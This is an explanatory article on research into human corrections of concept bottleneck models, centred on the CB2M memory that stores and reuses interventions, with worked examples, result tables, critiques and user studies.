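# Wolfgang Stammer's work on interventions in concept bottleneck models

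## Correcting a concept, and the case for reusing the correction

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first estimates a set of concepts, properties that a person can name and check in the input, such as "black beak" in a photograph of a bird. It then computes its answer from those estimates alone. Someone who notices a wrong estimate can overwrite it, and the model recomputes its answer. Researchers call this an intervention or a correction.

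Wolfgang Stammer is a computer scientist who works on models that people can inspect and correct in this way. He took his doctorate with Kristian Kersting at TU Darmstadt, stayed there as a postdoctoral researcher and then joined the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, according to *Welcome, Wolfgang Stammer!* (2025), a notice from the German research training group RTG Neuroexplicit Models. On his website, Stammer argues that AI systems should explain their decisions in concept-level statements that people can verify, and that communication should run both ways.

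In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2024), first author David Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues applied that idea to corrections, arguing that a correction is worth keeping after its first use.

### One correction, worked through

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and wrote it as f(g(x)), where x is the input, such as the pixels of a photograph. The bottleneck network g turns x into a list of numbers, one per concept, and the predictor f turns that list into the answer. It is called a bottleneck because f receives no other information about x.

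Suppose a model uses three concepts to tell crows from cormorants (all the numbers here are invented). In one photograph, long grass half hides a cormorant's feet, and g wrongly gives "webbed feet" a value of 0.1 on a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The predictor is linear, so for each species it multiplies every concept value by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

| Concept | Value from g | Value after correction | Weight for crow | Weight for cormorant |
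|---|---|---|---|---|
| black wings | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4 | 1 |
| hooked beak | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 | 1 |
| webbed feet | 0.1 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

Before the correction, "crow" scores 3.6 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 2.6 and "cormorant" scores 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.0, so the model answers "crow". A person looks at the picture, sees the webbing and sets the third value to 1. Now "crow" scores 3.6 − 0.8 − 2 = 0.8 and "cormorant" scores 0.9 + 0.8 + 3 = 4.7, so the model answers "cormorant", although g and f have not changed.

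Koh and colleagues tried this on two real tasks, using an oracle (a program that looks up the true label) in place of a human expert. One task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts. Correcting just two of them cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The other task was to identify which of 200 species appeared in each of 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 concepts. Accuracy also rose substantially, but only after the oracle corrected several groups of related concepts.

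Koh and colleagues call their own bird results optimistic. They set the concept labels by majority vote within each species, so every crow in the data is labeled as having black wings if most crows have them, and their oracle never makes a mistake. Under those conditions, a full set of corrected values nearly identifies the species.

In all of these tests, a correction applies to only one input. Nobody records the new value, so the model again classifies the next cormorant in long grass as a crow.

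### Choosing the concepts to correct

Research up to 2023 did reduce the work of making corrections, but in a different way, by reducing the number of concepts an expert has to check for each input. Koh and colleagues had gone through the bird concepts in random order, which wastes many questions. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared random order with several ways of ranking the concepts. One way is to rank them by uncertainty, starting with those for which g predicts values nearest 0.5. On the bird data, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 in order of uncertainty.

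That ranking can leave a confident mistake until late, as the invented example shows. The value nearest 0.5 is "hooked beak" at 0.8, so the expert would have to answer a question about the beak, where g is right, before getting to the feet. Another ranking that Shin and colleagues tested is based on how much each concept could change the species prediction. For each concept, it calculates how far the predicted probabilities of the species would move if the value were 0 and if it were 1, then weights the two shifts by the probability g gives each case. With the two scores converted to probabilities by a softmax, the feet get 0.12, the wings 0.07 and the beak 0.05, so the expert is asked about the feet first. This ranking takes more computation because f has to run about twice for every concept. It did best on a dataset of skin conditions, although its lead over random order was smaller there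 than the gains on birds.

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) had also proposed ways to select concepts, taking into account how much effort each question takes. Steinmann and colleagues point out that all of this work concerns the order of the questions. A better order saves the expert effort on the current photograph but not on the next one.

### Mistakes in g and mistakes in f

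Correcting a concept can fix only some mistakes. If g misreads a concept, as with the webbed feet, giving f the true value usually improves the answer. But f can also be wrong when all the concepts are correct. It may have learned to rely on a confounder, a feature that accompanied the right answer in the training data but doesn't in use. The person then has no concept to correct, and the answer stays wrong. The same happens if the concept set lacks something the task requires.

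Confounders can also enter through g. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of CBMs that Stammer co-supervised, gives the example of a model that links the concept "outdoors" with the sight of grass. That mistake appears as a false concept value, which a person can overwrite. Whether a correction helps therefore depends on where the confounder acts.

Stammer's earlier work dealt with f. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020; published at CVPR 2021) introduced CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of computer-generated scenes. In its three-class version, every scene of the first class contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training images but has a random colour in the test images. A predictor can therefore do very well in training by relying on grey. If the cube is red in a test image, such an f gives the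 wrong class even though g correctly outputs "red".

The remedy was to correct the explanation of the answer and retrain f. The method first estimates how much each attribute of each object contributed to the answer. A user then states which attributes should matter, and an added training penalty pushes f to rely on those attributes. Stammer and colleagues simulated the user by supplying the true class rules. Accuracy on the test images rose from 81.7% to 91.3%, compared with nearly 100% on images that still had the confounder.

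They had assumed that g was close to perfect. To check how much its errors mattered, they also retrained f on the true attributes instead of g's estimates, and test accuracy became nearly perfect. Much of the remaining gap therefore came from g, which their method did not change. In the 2024 paper, Steinmann and colleagues leave f unchanged and use corrections to deal with g's errors.

### Why g and f are trained apart

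For this to work, a true concept value has to lead f to a better answer, and whether it does depends on how the model learned. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the input, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's estimates.
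- In joint training, both learn at once, by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

Only the independent scheme trains f on the same kind of values that a person supplies in a correction. When Koh and colleagues used joint training on the x-rays with λ set to 0.01, the concept values drifted so far from their intended meaning that replacing them with the true ones slightly increased the error.

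A related problem is concept leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond the concept it stands for, either about other concepts or about the answer. A predictor trained on such values can come to depend on this extra information, which a person reading the concepts cannot see and a correction may remove.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how easily this happens. They had a CBM decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even using just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no 4s or 5s. The true concept values were always 0 and therefore useless for the task, so accuracy should have been 50%, but with sequential training it was 69%. This happened because g outputs a graded probability that varies with the shape of the digit, and f had learned to use that variation. Independent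 training prevents this because f is trained only on true values of 0 and 1. The probabilities f receives in use still contain the extra information, but it has not learned to use it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) adds that if the model also rounds the concept values to 0 or 1 before f receives them, leakage is impossible by definition.

In tests by Koh and colleagues, sequential models also gained from corrections, though less than independent ones, so Steinmann and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that corrections necessitate independent training. Independent training is still a sound choice, but without any corrections the independent model misclassified 24.0% of the bird photographs, compared with 19.9% for the joint model. Independent training also requires concept labels for both halves of the model, which Knab and colleagues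 list as a practical limitation.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) raises a more basic objection in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. He argues that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, and that some leakage is then benign because it supplies what the concepts leave out. In his experiments on the bird data, missing concepts hurt performance more in models that limit leakage, including independently trained ones. He also argues that a leaky model can still respond well to corrections if its training includes the case where every concept has its true value. If he is right, independent training is one way to make corrections work, but it hurts performance when the concept list is short.

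### The argument for keeping corrections

With these limits in place, the case that Steinmann and colleagues make for reuse comes down to three premises:

1. A correction shows where the model fails.
2. Similar inputs fail in similar ways.
3. People tire of giving the same correction again and again.

Stammer and his coauthors conclude that a concept bottleneck model should store the corrections people make to its concepts and apply them to similar inputs, so that people don't have to repeat them. They built a memory, CB2M, to do this.

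The first premise is hard to dispute as long as the person is right, which the paper assumes throughout. Steinmann and colleagues simulated the corrections in their experiments, so they had no users to observe. For the claim about fatigue, they cite a 2014 article on interactive machine learning by Saleema Amershi and others. In the earlier paper, Stammer and colleagues had also called it very tedious to correct explanations one sample at a time, and they tried a single rule for all images, "never use grey". The rule raised test accuracy on the class with the grey cube from 53.0% to 83.5%, but the average over all classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, well within the variation between runs. The argument depends little on the claim about fatigue, since an expert who never tired would still cost money.

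The premise that similar inputs share the same mistakes needs evidence, because reuse does harm when it fails. Suppose a crow is photographed in the same long grass as the cormorant, but this time g makes no mistake, giving 0.9 for black wings, 0.1 for a hooked beak and 0.1 for webbed feet. The model correctly answers "crow", by 3.3 to 1.3. Applying the stored correction from the cormorant sets "webbed feet" to 1, and the model then wrongly answers "cormorant", by 4.0 to 1.5.

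Reusing corrections made no difference in one of the 2024 paper's experiments, which used an ordinary set of handwritten digits. The concept was the digit, and the answer was whether it was odd or even. The plain CBM already got 97.7% of the answers right, and its few mistakes were outliers with little in common. No test image was close enough to a stored mistake for a correction to be applied, so accuracy did not change. Steinmann and colleagues therefore expect reuse to help when errors are systematic, for example because one digit was rare in the training data or because the images have changed since training.

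## Storing corrections and applying them to new images

CB2M (concept bottleneck memory model) leaves g and f unchanged, so it helps only if its memory can match new images to old ones that share the same mistake. Most of the design therefore concerns how to measure similarity and how much similarity to require for a match.

### Copying a correction, step by step

The memory has two linked parts. One holds past mistakes, and the other holds the interventions that corrected them. CB2M stores a mistake as an encoding, the list of numbers by which g represents an image just before its last layer. For the handwritten digits, an encoding has 120 numbers. Reuse takes four steps:

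1. A person corrects an image. CB2M stores the image's encoding and the corrected concept values, and links the two.
2. A new image arrives, and g computes its encoding.
3. CB2M measures the Euclidean distance from the new encoding to each stored one. This is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two lists.
4. If the nearest stored encoding lies within a threshold, t_d, CB2M copies the linked correction over g's estimates. Otherwise the estimates stand. In both cases f then computes the answer.

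Suppose each encoding in the crow and cormorant example has just two numbers (again invented). The corrected cormorant has the encoding (2.0, 1.0). A second cormorant in long grass has (2.3, 1.4), which is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 away. The crow in the same grass has (3.2, 2.6), which is √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2.0 away. With t_d at 1, the stored correction adds webbed feet to the second cormorant's concepts and leaves the crow's correct values unchanged. With t_d at 2.5, it also adds webbed feet to the crow's concepts, and the model wrongly classifies the crow as a cormorant.

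Comparing encodings makes more sense than comparing pixels because the last layer of g computes the concept values from the encoding alone, so two images with nearly the same encoding get nearly the same values. If both images show the same thing, values that are wrong for one are also wrong for the other. However, a small distance between encodings does not guarantee that the images show the same thing.

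### Setting the threshold

A low t_d leaves most mistakes in place, and a high one spoils correct answers. To find the limit, Steinmann and colleagues call an intervention valid for an image if it does not make the answer worse. Let y be the true answer for image x, and c′ the concept values after the intervention. The intervention is valid if

f(g(x)) = y implies f(c′) = y.

This definition is lenient because if the model's answer was already wrong, any intervention counts as valid, even one that leaves the answer wrong. The rule then takes the largest t_d at which an intervention valid for one image is also valid for every image within that distance. In the invented example, t_d has to stay below 2.0 so that the correction isn't applied to the crow.

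Nobody can check this for all images, so Steinmann and colleagues instead require that accuracy over a whole dataset be at least as high with the memory as without it. This rule is weaker than the first, although they present the two as the same, because it allows CB2M to make ten correct answers wrong if it corrects ten others. To apply it, they fill the memory with the model's mistakes on a validation set, take the corrections from the true labels, and try values of t_d on the training images. The search takes little compute because no value requires retraining.

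### Results on four tasks

Steinmann and colleagues tested the reuse of stored corrections on one set of bird photographs and three sets of digits. For all three digit sets, the task was to classify each digit as odd or even.

- For the birds, they stored corrections for the original test photographs from CUB, the 200-species dataset that Koh and colleagues used. CB2M then had to classify altered copies of those photographs, with changed colours, blur, blacked-out areas or one of two kinds of noise.
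- For the unbalanced digits, they removed 95% of the 9s from the training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The corrections came from validation images with the usual share of 9s.
- For the coloured digits, each digit had its own colour in training but a random colour in the test. Colour is thus a confounder that misleads g. The corrections came from a tenth of the test images, which they set aside for the purpose.
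- For the house numbers, they trained a model on MNIST and tested it on SVHN, a collection of digits photographed on buildings.

They compared CB2M with the plain CBM and, on the first three tasks, also with a CBM fine-tuned on the data behind the corrections. The table gives the share of correct final answers.

| Task | Plain CBM | Fine-tuned CBM | CB2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered birds | 64.8% | 74.7% | 69.1% |
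| Unbalanced digits | 91.2% | 91.8% | 94.0% |
| Coloured digits | 68.6% | 88.1% | 74.9% |
| House numbers | 51.0% | – | 57.3% |

CB2M beat the plain CBM on every task, by 2.8 to 6.3 points. The result for unbalanced digits does not depend on 9 being the rare digit. When Steinmann and colleagues made each of the other digits rare in turn, CB2M raised average accuracy from 92.9% to 95.0%. The bird result varied more, with a standard deviation across the alterations of 5.5 points, which is larger than the gain. The two kinds of noise moved the encodings so far that CB2M found many fewer matches. On the house numbers, the plain CBM was barely better than chance, and CB2M remained close to chance.

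The gains look much larger on the images that CB2M actually changed:

| Task | Images changed | Correct before | Correct after | Mistakes missed | Needless corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered birds | 289 | 5.0% | 88.7% | 87% | 0.8% |
| Unbalanced digits | 416 | 22.5% | 93.7% | 64% | 1.1% |
| Coloured digits | 913 | 20.1% | 85.9% | 73% | 3.2% |

On the birds, accuracy rose by 83.7 points on 289 images, or about 242 more correct answers. The test set has nearly 6,000 photographs, so this adds only about 4 points overall. CB2M works well on the images where it intervenes, but it missed 87% of the model's mistakes on the birds and well over half on both sets of digits. Steinmann and colleagues accept these misses in exchange for reliability, and add that many of them are outliers that a memory of similar cases would not catch.

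The last column gives needless corrections as a share of all the images that the model already got right, which is a large group. They make up a much larger share of the images that CB2M changed. The model had already got 20.1% of the changed coloured digits right. A needless correction cannot improve the answer, and it does harm only if it makes the answer wrong.

Steinmann and colleagues report that concept accuracy over all the altered birds rose from 94.7% to 98.7%, which conflicts with their other numbers. Accuracy on the changed images rose from 86.4% to 99.0%. If only 289 of the nearly 6,000 images were changed, the overall rise should be about 0.6 points, not the reported 4.

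A larger memory does not always make CB2M more accurate. Steinmann and colleagues also ran it with 25%, 50% and 75% of the available corrections, and found that it improved on the plain CBM even with the smaller memories. On the images that CB2M changed, accuracy fell as the memory grew. With more stored mistakes, more of the space of encodings lies within t_d of one of them, so more images get a correction that doesn't fit. Steinmann and colleagues suggest combining the corrections from several near matches instead of copying the nearest, but did not try it.

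### How much of this is generalisation

Steinmann and colleagues say that CB2M generalises interventions to unseen images, but the bird test supports this only for altered copies of photographs whose originals are in CB2M's memory. A blurred photograph of a cormorant, for example, can match its own sharp original. They offer the altered copies as a stand-in for similar images in real use, such as the same scene in different light, which is fair for a fixed camera that records one scene all day. The test does not establish that a correction for one cormorant helps with a photograph of another.

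The digit tests do use different images for the corrections and the evaluation. A second doubt, about both the digit and bird tests, is that when CB2M copies a correction, it comes close to copying the label of the nearest stored mistake. The paper does not put it this way, but it follows from the kind of intervention used. Steinmann and colleagues describe their interventions as "full", meaning that they supply every concept value a person could read from the image. For the digits, that value is the digit, which determines whether the answer is odd or even. For the birds, the majority-vote labels nearly identify the species.

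The published concept accuracies give a rough estimate of how often CB2M copied the right digit. If the model uses ten yes-or-no concepts, one per digit, a wrongly copied digit makes two of the ten values wrong, those for the copied digit and the true digit, so concept accuracy on that image is 80%. On the changed images, concept accuracy was 98.7% for the unbalanced digits, 95.5% for the coloured digits and 87.3% for the house numbers. By this estimate, CB2M copied the right digit in about 94%, 78% and 37% of cases. On the house numbers, most of the roughly 7,800 copied corrections would have given the wrong digit, and some of the resulting answers were right only because the wrong digit and the true one were both odd or both even.

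Steinmann and colleagues do not report two useful tests. The first would use a memory that stores partial corrections, which would test reuse at the level of concepts more fairly. If the memory held only "webbed feet = 1" from the cormorant, it might also help with a goose in long grass, where copying the species would do harm. The second would use a memory that ignores concepts and copies the final answer from the nearest mistake. If it did as well as CB2M, the concepts would add nothing to reuse beyond a way for people to enter the label.

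### Why not just retrain the model

Fine-tuning was more accurate than CB2M on two of the three tasks that allow a comparison. On the coloured digits it was ahead by 13 points. Steinmann and colleagues call the two methods "on par" on the other tasks, but for the birds that judgement relies on the wide spread in CB2M's results. The comparison also depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts. After one pass through the data, the fine-tuned models reached 67.4% on the birds, 91.8% on the unbalanced digits and 70.6% on the coloured ones, all below CB2M. The higher results took ten passes for the birds and five for the digits.

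The gap on coloured digits probably arises because fine-tuning can train g to rely less on colour in every image. CB2M leaves that reliance unchanged and corrects predictions only for images close to a stored mistake.

Steinmann and colleagues answer that a memory needs no retraining, that people can inspect it, and that they can remove a correction that turns out to be wrong. Avoiding retraining is a weak argument here, since it saves only five passes through a set of small digit images. Being able to remove corrections is a better argument, because a wrong correction is a single entry in CB2M's memory, while its effect on a network's weights is hard to find and undo.

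Retraining can also start from feedback on the concepts themselves. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) argue that corrections to single images fix only "surface errors", so the same flaw returns on new images. In their method, CBDebug, a person reviews the model's list of concepts once and removes those that should not matter, such as "beach" in a bird classifier. The program then scores every training image for the unwanted concepts and gives more weight to images that break the usual pattern, such as a waterbird on grass. It also alters images that follow the pattern, for example by adding a picture of bamboo to a waterbird on water, to weaken the pattern further. Finally, it retrains both parts of the model.

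CBDebug improved accuracy by up to 26% over the original model on the group of images classified least accurately. It suits flaws that a person can identify and that affect the whole task. CB2M doesn't require a person to identify the flaw, only to say what is in the image.

### Spreading a correction within one image

Other researchers have extended a correction to other concepts in the same image, and Knab and colleagues describe two examples from 2024. Singhi and others trained an extra module that updates the remaining concepts after a person corrects one. Vandenhirtz and others had the model learn which concepts tend to occur together, so that changing one shifts the related ones. In the invented example, confirming the webbed feet might also raise the value for a hooked beak.

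These methods reduce the number of questions a person has to answer about the current image, and CB2M does the same for later images. In principle they could be combined, so that a person corrects one concept, the model adjusts the others, and the memory stores the result. The risk is that the memory would then hold the model's guesses alongside values a person had checked. Knab and colleagues still list as an open question how corrections should spread across concepts.

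### When the images change

The weak result on house numbers could arise because f fails to use correct values when the images look unfamiliar, or because CB2M supplies the wrong values. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, provide evidence against the first cause. They added noise to test images and had a simulated expert correct more and more concepts. Once the expert had corrected every concept, the accuracy of plain CBMs on noisy images matched their accuracy on clean ones. A correction sets a concept to a fixed value such as 1, so f receives the same input however noisy the image is.

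This suggests that matching is the weak part of CB2M when the images change. Steinmann and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the encodings of the house numbers are less concentrated than those of the handwritten digits. The estimate that only about 37% of the copied digits were right also fits this.

In some newer models, even a true correction loses much of its effect on noisy images. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers computed from the image, so they leak by design. This leakage can improve accuracy. With only a quarter of the bird concepts, a concept embedding model classified 74.4% of clean photographs correctly, against 56.5% for a plain CBM. But after a correction, the list for "present" still comes from the image, and noise distorts it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Their model, MixCEM, combines a fixed list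 for each concept with a part that depends on the image, and shrinks the image-dependent part when g is uncertain. It did as well as the concept embedding model on clean photographs, at 74.5%, and corrections on noisy images helped it much more.

Steinmann and colleagues propose combining CB2M with concept embedding models in future work, and say that CB2M needs only access to the encodings and a way to intervene. Leakage poisoning suggests that these requirements are not enough, at least where images may change after training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues mention CB2M as one way to improve interventions but leave it out of their comparison, so nobody has yet measured how well copied corrections work in concept embedding models.

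Whether corrections help also depends on the choice of concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark with artificial images of robots, a suitable concept set meant that correcting the concepts a model was unsure of made most models more accurate. With automatically generated concept sets, corrections could make models less accurate. A memory would reapply these harmful corrections to every image it matched.

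### Corrections from people

A full correction of one bird image covers up to 112 concepts in 28 groups. This is easy to simulate, but most people wouldn't check that many concepts for a single photograph. Knab and colleagues say that tests of interventions with real users are still scarce.

The largest one so far is by Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, with 705 participants in two studies. They limited the model to six concepts to keep the task manageable. In the first study, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". Without help they were right 76% of the time. Seeing the model's answer raised this to 81%, and seeing its concepts as well raised it to 83%, although the differences between the kinds of help were not statistically significant. Participants who could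 also change the concepts did no better, at 83%. The second study asked people to tell two species of sparrow apart. Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues found that a CBM improved decisions only when people found the task hard, could easily recognise the concepts and actively used the option to change them.

Their participants corrected one item at a time, with no memory to store corrections for later items. The email study still shows a difficulty with reusing corrections, because whether a message applies time pressure is partly a matter of opinion, and CB2M would copy one person's opinion to every similar message.

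## Choosing which errors a person should correct

CB2M can copy a correction only after someone has made one. Steinmann and colleagues also propose using its memory of past mistakes to find new images that resemble them, which a person can then check. Without such a guide, a person looking for errors among the bird photographs would check about three correct answers for every wrong one.

### Flagging images that resemble past mistakes

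CB2M first fills its memory using labelled images, such as the validation set. It stores an image's encoding if the model's final answer is wrong and its concept accuracy on that image is below a threshold, t_a. The threshold excludes images on which g predicted the concepts correctly but f still failed, since a person would have no concepts to correct. Steinmann and colleagues used values of t_a between 0.97 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.99 requires at least two wrong concepts out of 112 for the bird images, but only one out of ten for the digits.

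CB2M then flags a new image if at least k stored encodings lie within a distance t_d of the image's encoding. In the experiments, k ranged from 1 to 5.

Suppose the memory holds the two cormorants from the invented example, at (2.0, 1.0) and (2.3, 1.4). A third cormorant at (2.6, 1.2) is 0.63 from one and 0.36 from the other, so with t_d at 1 and k at 2, CB2M flags it. The crow at (3.2, 2.6) is 2.0 and 1.5 away, so CB2M does not flag it. If t_d were 1.6, one stored mistake would be in range, and CB2M would flag the crow with k at 1 but not with k at 2. A higher k prevents a single odd entry in the memory from triggering a flag.

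Steinmann and colleagues tuned t_d separately for flagging and for copying. On the birds, the value was 10 to 12 for flagging and 3.5 for copying. A larger value for flagging makes sense, because a needless flag only wastes someone's time, while a bad copy can spoil a correct answer. On the coloured digits, however, the value was smaller for flagging than for copying.

### Comparison with the model's own confidence

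A simpler method needs no memory. The model converts its scores into probabilities with a softmax, and a low probability for the top answer suggests a mistake. In the invented example, scores of 2.6 for "crow" and 2.0 for "cormorant" give "crow" a probability of only 65%, so a person would probably see that photograph.

This method misses mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. If g has learned to read a digit's colour instead of its shape, a misleading colour can lead the model to assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Steinmann and colleagues add that softmax also picks up errors that originate in f, which a person cannot fix by correcting a concept.

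They compared the methods by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen mistake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores about 50%.

| Task | Softmax | CB2M | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 83.7 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Birds with coloured patches | 77.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| Unbalanced digits | 90.7 | 88.7 | 90.7 |
| Coloured digits | 65.7 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
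| Ordinary digits | 93.3 | 64.6 | – |

For the patched birds, Steinmann and colleagues added a small coloured patch to a corner of every training and validation photograph, using the same colour for all photographs of a species. The test photographs had no patches.

CB2M clearly does better only on the two tasks with a confounder, by 7.7 and 17.7 points. On both, the methods had access to a few images without the confounder. CB2M could store the mistakes these images revealed, but softmax uses them only to set the cut-off below which an answer counts as suspicious. AUROC does not depend on that cut-off, so the extra images could not raise softmax's score. A fairer comparison would include a small network trained on the same images to predict mistakes. Steinmann and colleagues mention a 2019 method of this kind, by Ramalho and Miranda, but don't include it in the comparison.

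On the ordinary digits, CB2M did little better than guessing. As with copying, Steinmann and colleagues' explanation is that the model's few mistakes there do not resemble one another. These mistakes also lie close to the boundary between two answers, where softmax probabilities are low. Softmax also scored higher on average, 91.2 to 83.8, when each of the digits 0 to 8 in turn was the rare one.

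The two methods can be combined by flagging an image when either method flags it, or only when both do. Steinmann and colleagues used the validation set to choose between these rules, and the combination matched or slightly beat the better method on all four tasks where they tried it. Using both therefore makes sense for someone who doesn't know in advance whether a model's mistakes share a cause.

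### What correcting the flagged images gains

A good ranking of suspicious images is only useful if correcting them improves the answers. Steinmann and colleagues measure this by normalized relative improvement (NRI), the share of the possible gain in accuracy that the corrections achieve:

NRI = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

They estimate the best possible accuracy, for example by giving f the true concepts on the validation set. If a model's accuracy is 70% before the corrections and 90% after them, and the best possible accuracy is 95%, its NRI is 20/25, or 80%.

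The table gives the NRI over the whole test set after a simulated person corrected every flagged image, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Task | Random choice | Softmax | CB2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 34.3 ± 5.7 | 70.1 ± 3.1 | 75.5 ± 4.5 |
| Unbalanced digits | 13.2 ± 4.2 | 62.1 ± 4.9 | 69.6 ± 4.1 |
| Coloured digits | 60.0 ± 9.8 | 87.3 ± 0.8 | 89.7 ± 6.1 |
| Ordinary digits | 1.6 ± 0.7 | 57.6 ± 1.5 | 5.9 ± 2.9 |

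Both methods clearly beat random choice on the first three tasks. CB2M leads softmax by 5.4 points on the birds, which is not much more than the spread between runs.

Corrections to the flagged images worked about equally well whether softmax or CB2M had chosen them. On these images alone, the NRI on the birds was 96.3 for softmax and 95.9 for CB2M, and on the digits it was 100 for both. Steinmann and colleagues take their results as a hint that CB2M finds mistakes "more suitable for interventions", but these figures, which are their own, count against that.

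CB2M's lead must then come from catching more of the mistakes, which it could do by flagging more images. Steinmann and colleagues do not report how many images each method flagged, but the random method's scores allow a rough estimate. Correcting a random third of the images removes about a third of the mistakes, so its score of 34.3 on the birds suggests that it flagged roughly 2,000 of the nearly 6,000 test photographs. If CB2M flagged a similar number, a person would have to judge 28 groups of concepts for each photograph, or about 56,000 groups in total.

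To reduce that work, Steinmann and colleagues combined CB2M's flags with one of the rankings that Shin and colleagues had tested, which starts with the concepts that could change the answer most. Correcting 10 of the 28 groups gave about 60% of the possible gain, and correcting more than 19 added almost nothing. This reduction is useful, but ten questions per photograph is still a lot to ask of a person.

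### When the person is wrong

All these results depend on the person supplying correct values. Steinmann and colleagues assume this only for concepts visible in the image, and argue that people find it easier to name a bird's colour than its species. But their bird simulation also includes concepts that aren't visible. Bogani and colleagues point out that the labels apply to whole species, so a bird photographed from behind may still be labelled "striped breast". The simulated expert would then supply a value that a real expert could not see.

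In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to each label all 28 concept groups in two bird photographs. Participants could divide probability among several options, for instance when a bird's back was out of view. They tended to set high probabilities too high and low ones too low, and a few were very poorly calibrated. When Collins and colleagues used these labels as corrections in concept embedding models, some corrected a wrong prediction and others made a correct prediction wrong.

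A flag may lead people to the images they are least reliable on. If long grass prevents g from detecting a cormorant's feet, the expert may not be able to see them either. Collins and colleagues warn against asking about a concept that is hard for both the model and the person. An expert who cannot see the feet also has no good value to enter, because many CBMs use zero for "absent", "unknown" and "little evidence" alike, as Knab and colleagues note.

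Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the person's reliability into the decision to ask. For each concept, their model can answer "present" or "absent" or hand the question to a person. In training, a wrong value from the model costs 1. Asking costs λ, plus 1 if the person is wrong. On average, then, asking pays only if

chance that the model is wrong − chance that the person is wrong > λ.

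With λ at 0.1, a photograph with hidden feet should not go to a person who is wrong about them 25% of the time if the model is wrong 30% of the time. CB2M would flag the photograph anyway, because its rule depends only on the model's mistakes.

Pugnana and colleagues tested this on the birds, simulating human answers from the uncertainty the original annotators recorded. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and handing concepts to these simulated people did not improve the final answers overall, though it could still help on individual images. For one sparrow partly hidden by grass, the model handed over five of the 112 concepts and then predicted the right species, which it would otherwise have missed.

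In the experiments of *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), models that gained more from correct interventions also lost more from incorrect ones. Independent training makes f rely on the concept values, so it does not protect against false ones.

### What people do when they can change concepts

Two teams have observed people using the option to intervene. One of them, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), ran a study with experts and another with lay people in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten images as melanoma or a harmless growth, with help from a CBM that used 22 concepts and was right on 70% of these images. In the second, 104 people each played 15 games of Blackjack, 14 of them with advice from an accurate or a less accurate model. Half of these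 players could use sliders to change the model's concepts, such as the total value of their cards.

In their email and sparrow studies, Bogani and colleagues gave each participant ten items, always including two that the model got wrong. One group in each study could switch the model's concepts on and off. Many people in both teams' studies never used the option:

| Task | Could change concepts | Did so at least once |
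|---|---|---|
| Skin images | 12 | 7 |
| Blackjack | 52 | 23 |
| Emails | 87 | 56 |
| Sparrows | 86 | 56 |

Furby and colleagues found that people's changes to the concepts often made them more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's answers. Only 14 of the experts' 93 interventions changed the model's answer. The exception was the less accurate Blackjack model, whose answers improved or stayed the same. The experts who intervened made the right diagnosis 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weigh concepts differently from people, so a person may correct a value that hardly affects the answer.

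Their studies have clear limits. Bogani and colleagues object that each Blackjack group had only 13 people, that the game is not a typical task for a CBM, and that sliders are a confusing way to set a true-or-false concept. The expert study also had no group that worked without the model.

The larger studies had mixed results. On the emails, participants were right 82% of the time when they changed a concept and 83% when they did not. On the sparrows, the figures were 88% and 79%. Overall accuracy on the sparrows was 73% without help, 79% when participants saw the model's answer, 82% when they also saw its concepts, and 83% when they could also change those concepts. Excluding participants who never changed a concept raised the last figure to 86%, significantly above the 79% for those who saw only the model's answer, although people who choose to intervene may be more motivated.

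### Storing what people change

Neither team tested a memory. Their results still suggest what one would contain, because CB2M stores an intervention whenever someone makes one.

Many changes are not meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues counted an intervention as an error correction only if the person changed the concept once and set it close to 0 or 1. By that measure, 45 of the experts' 93 interventions and 160 of the Blackjack players' 243 were not corrections, and were often attempts to see how the model would react. The experts also moved 11 values back to near their starting points, and the players moved back 60. A memory should therefore store the final values only after the person confirms them.

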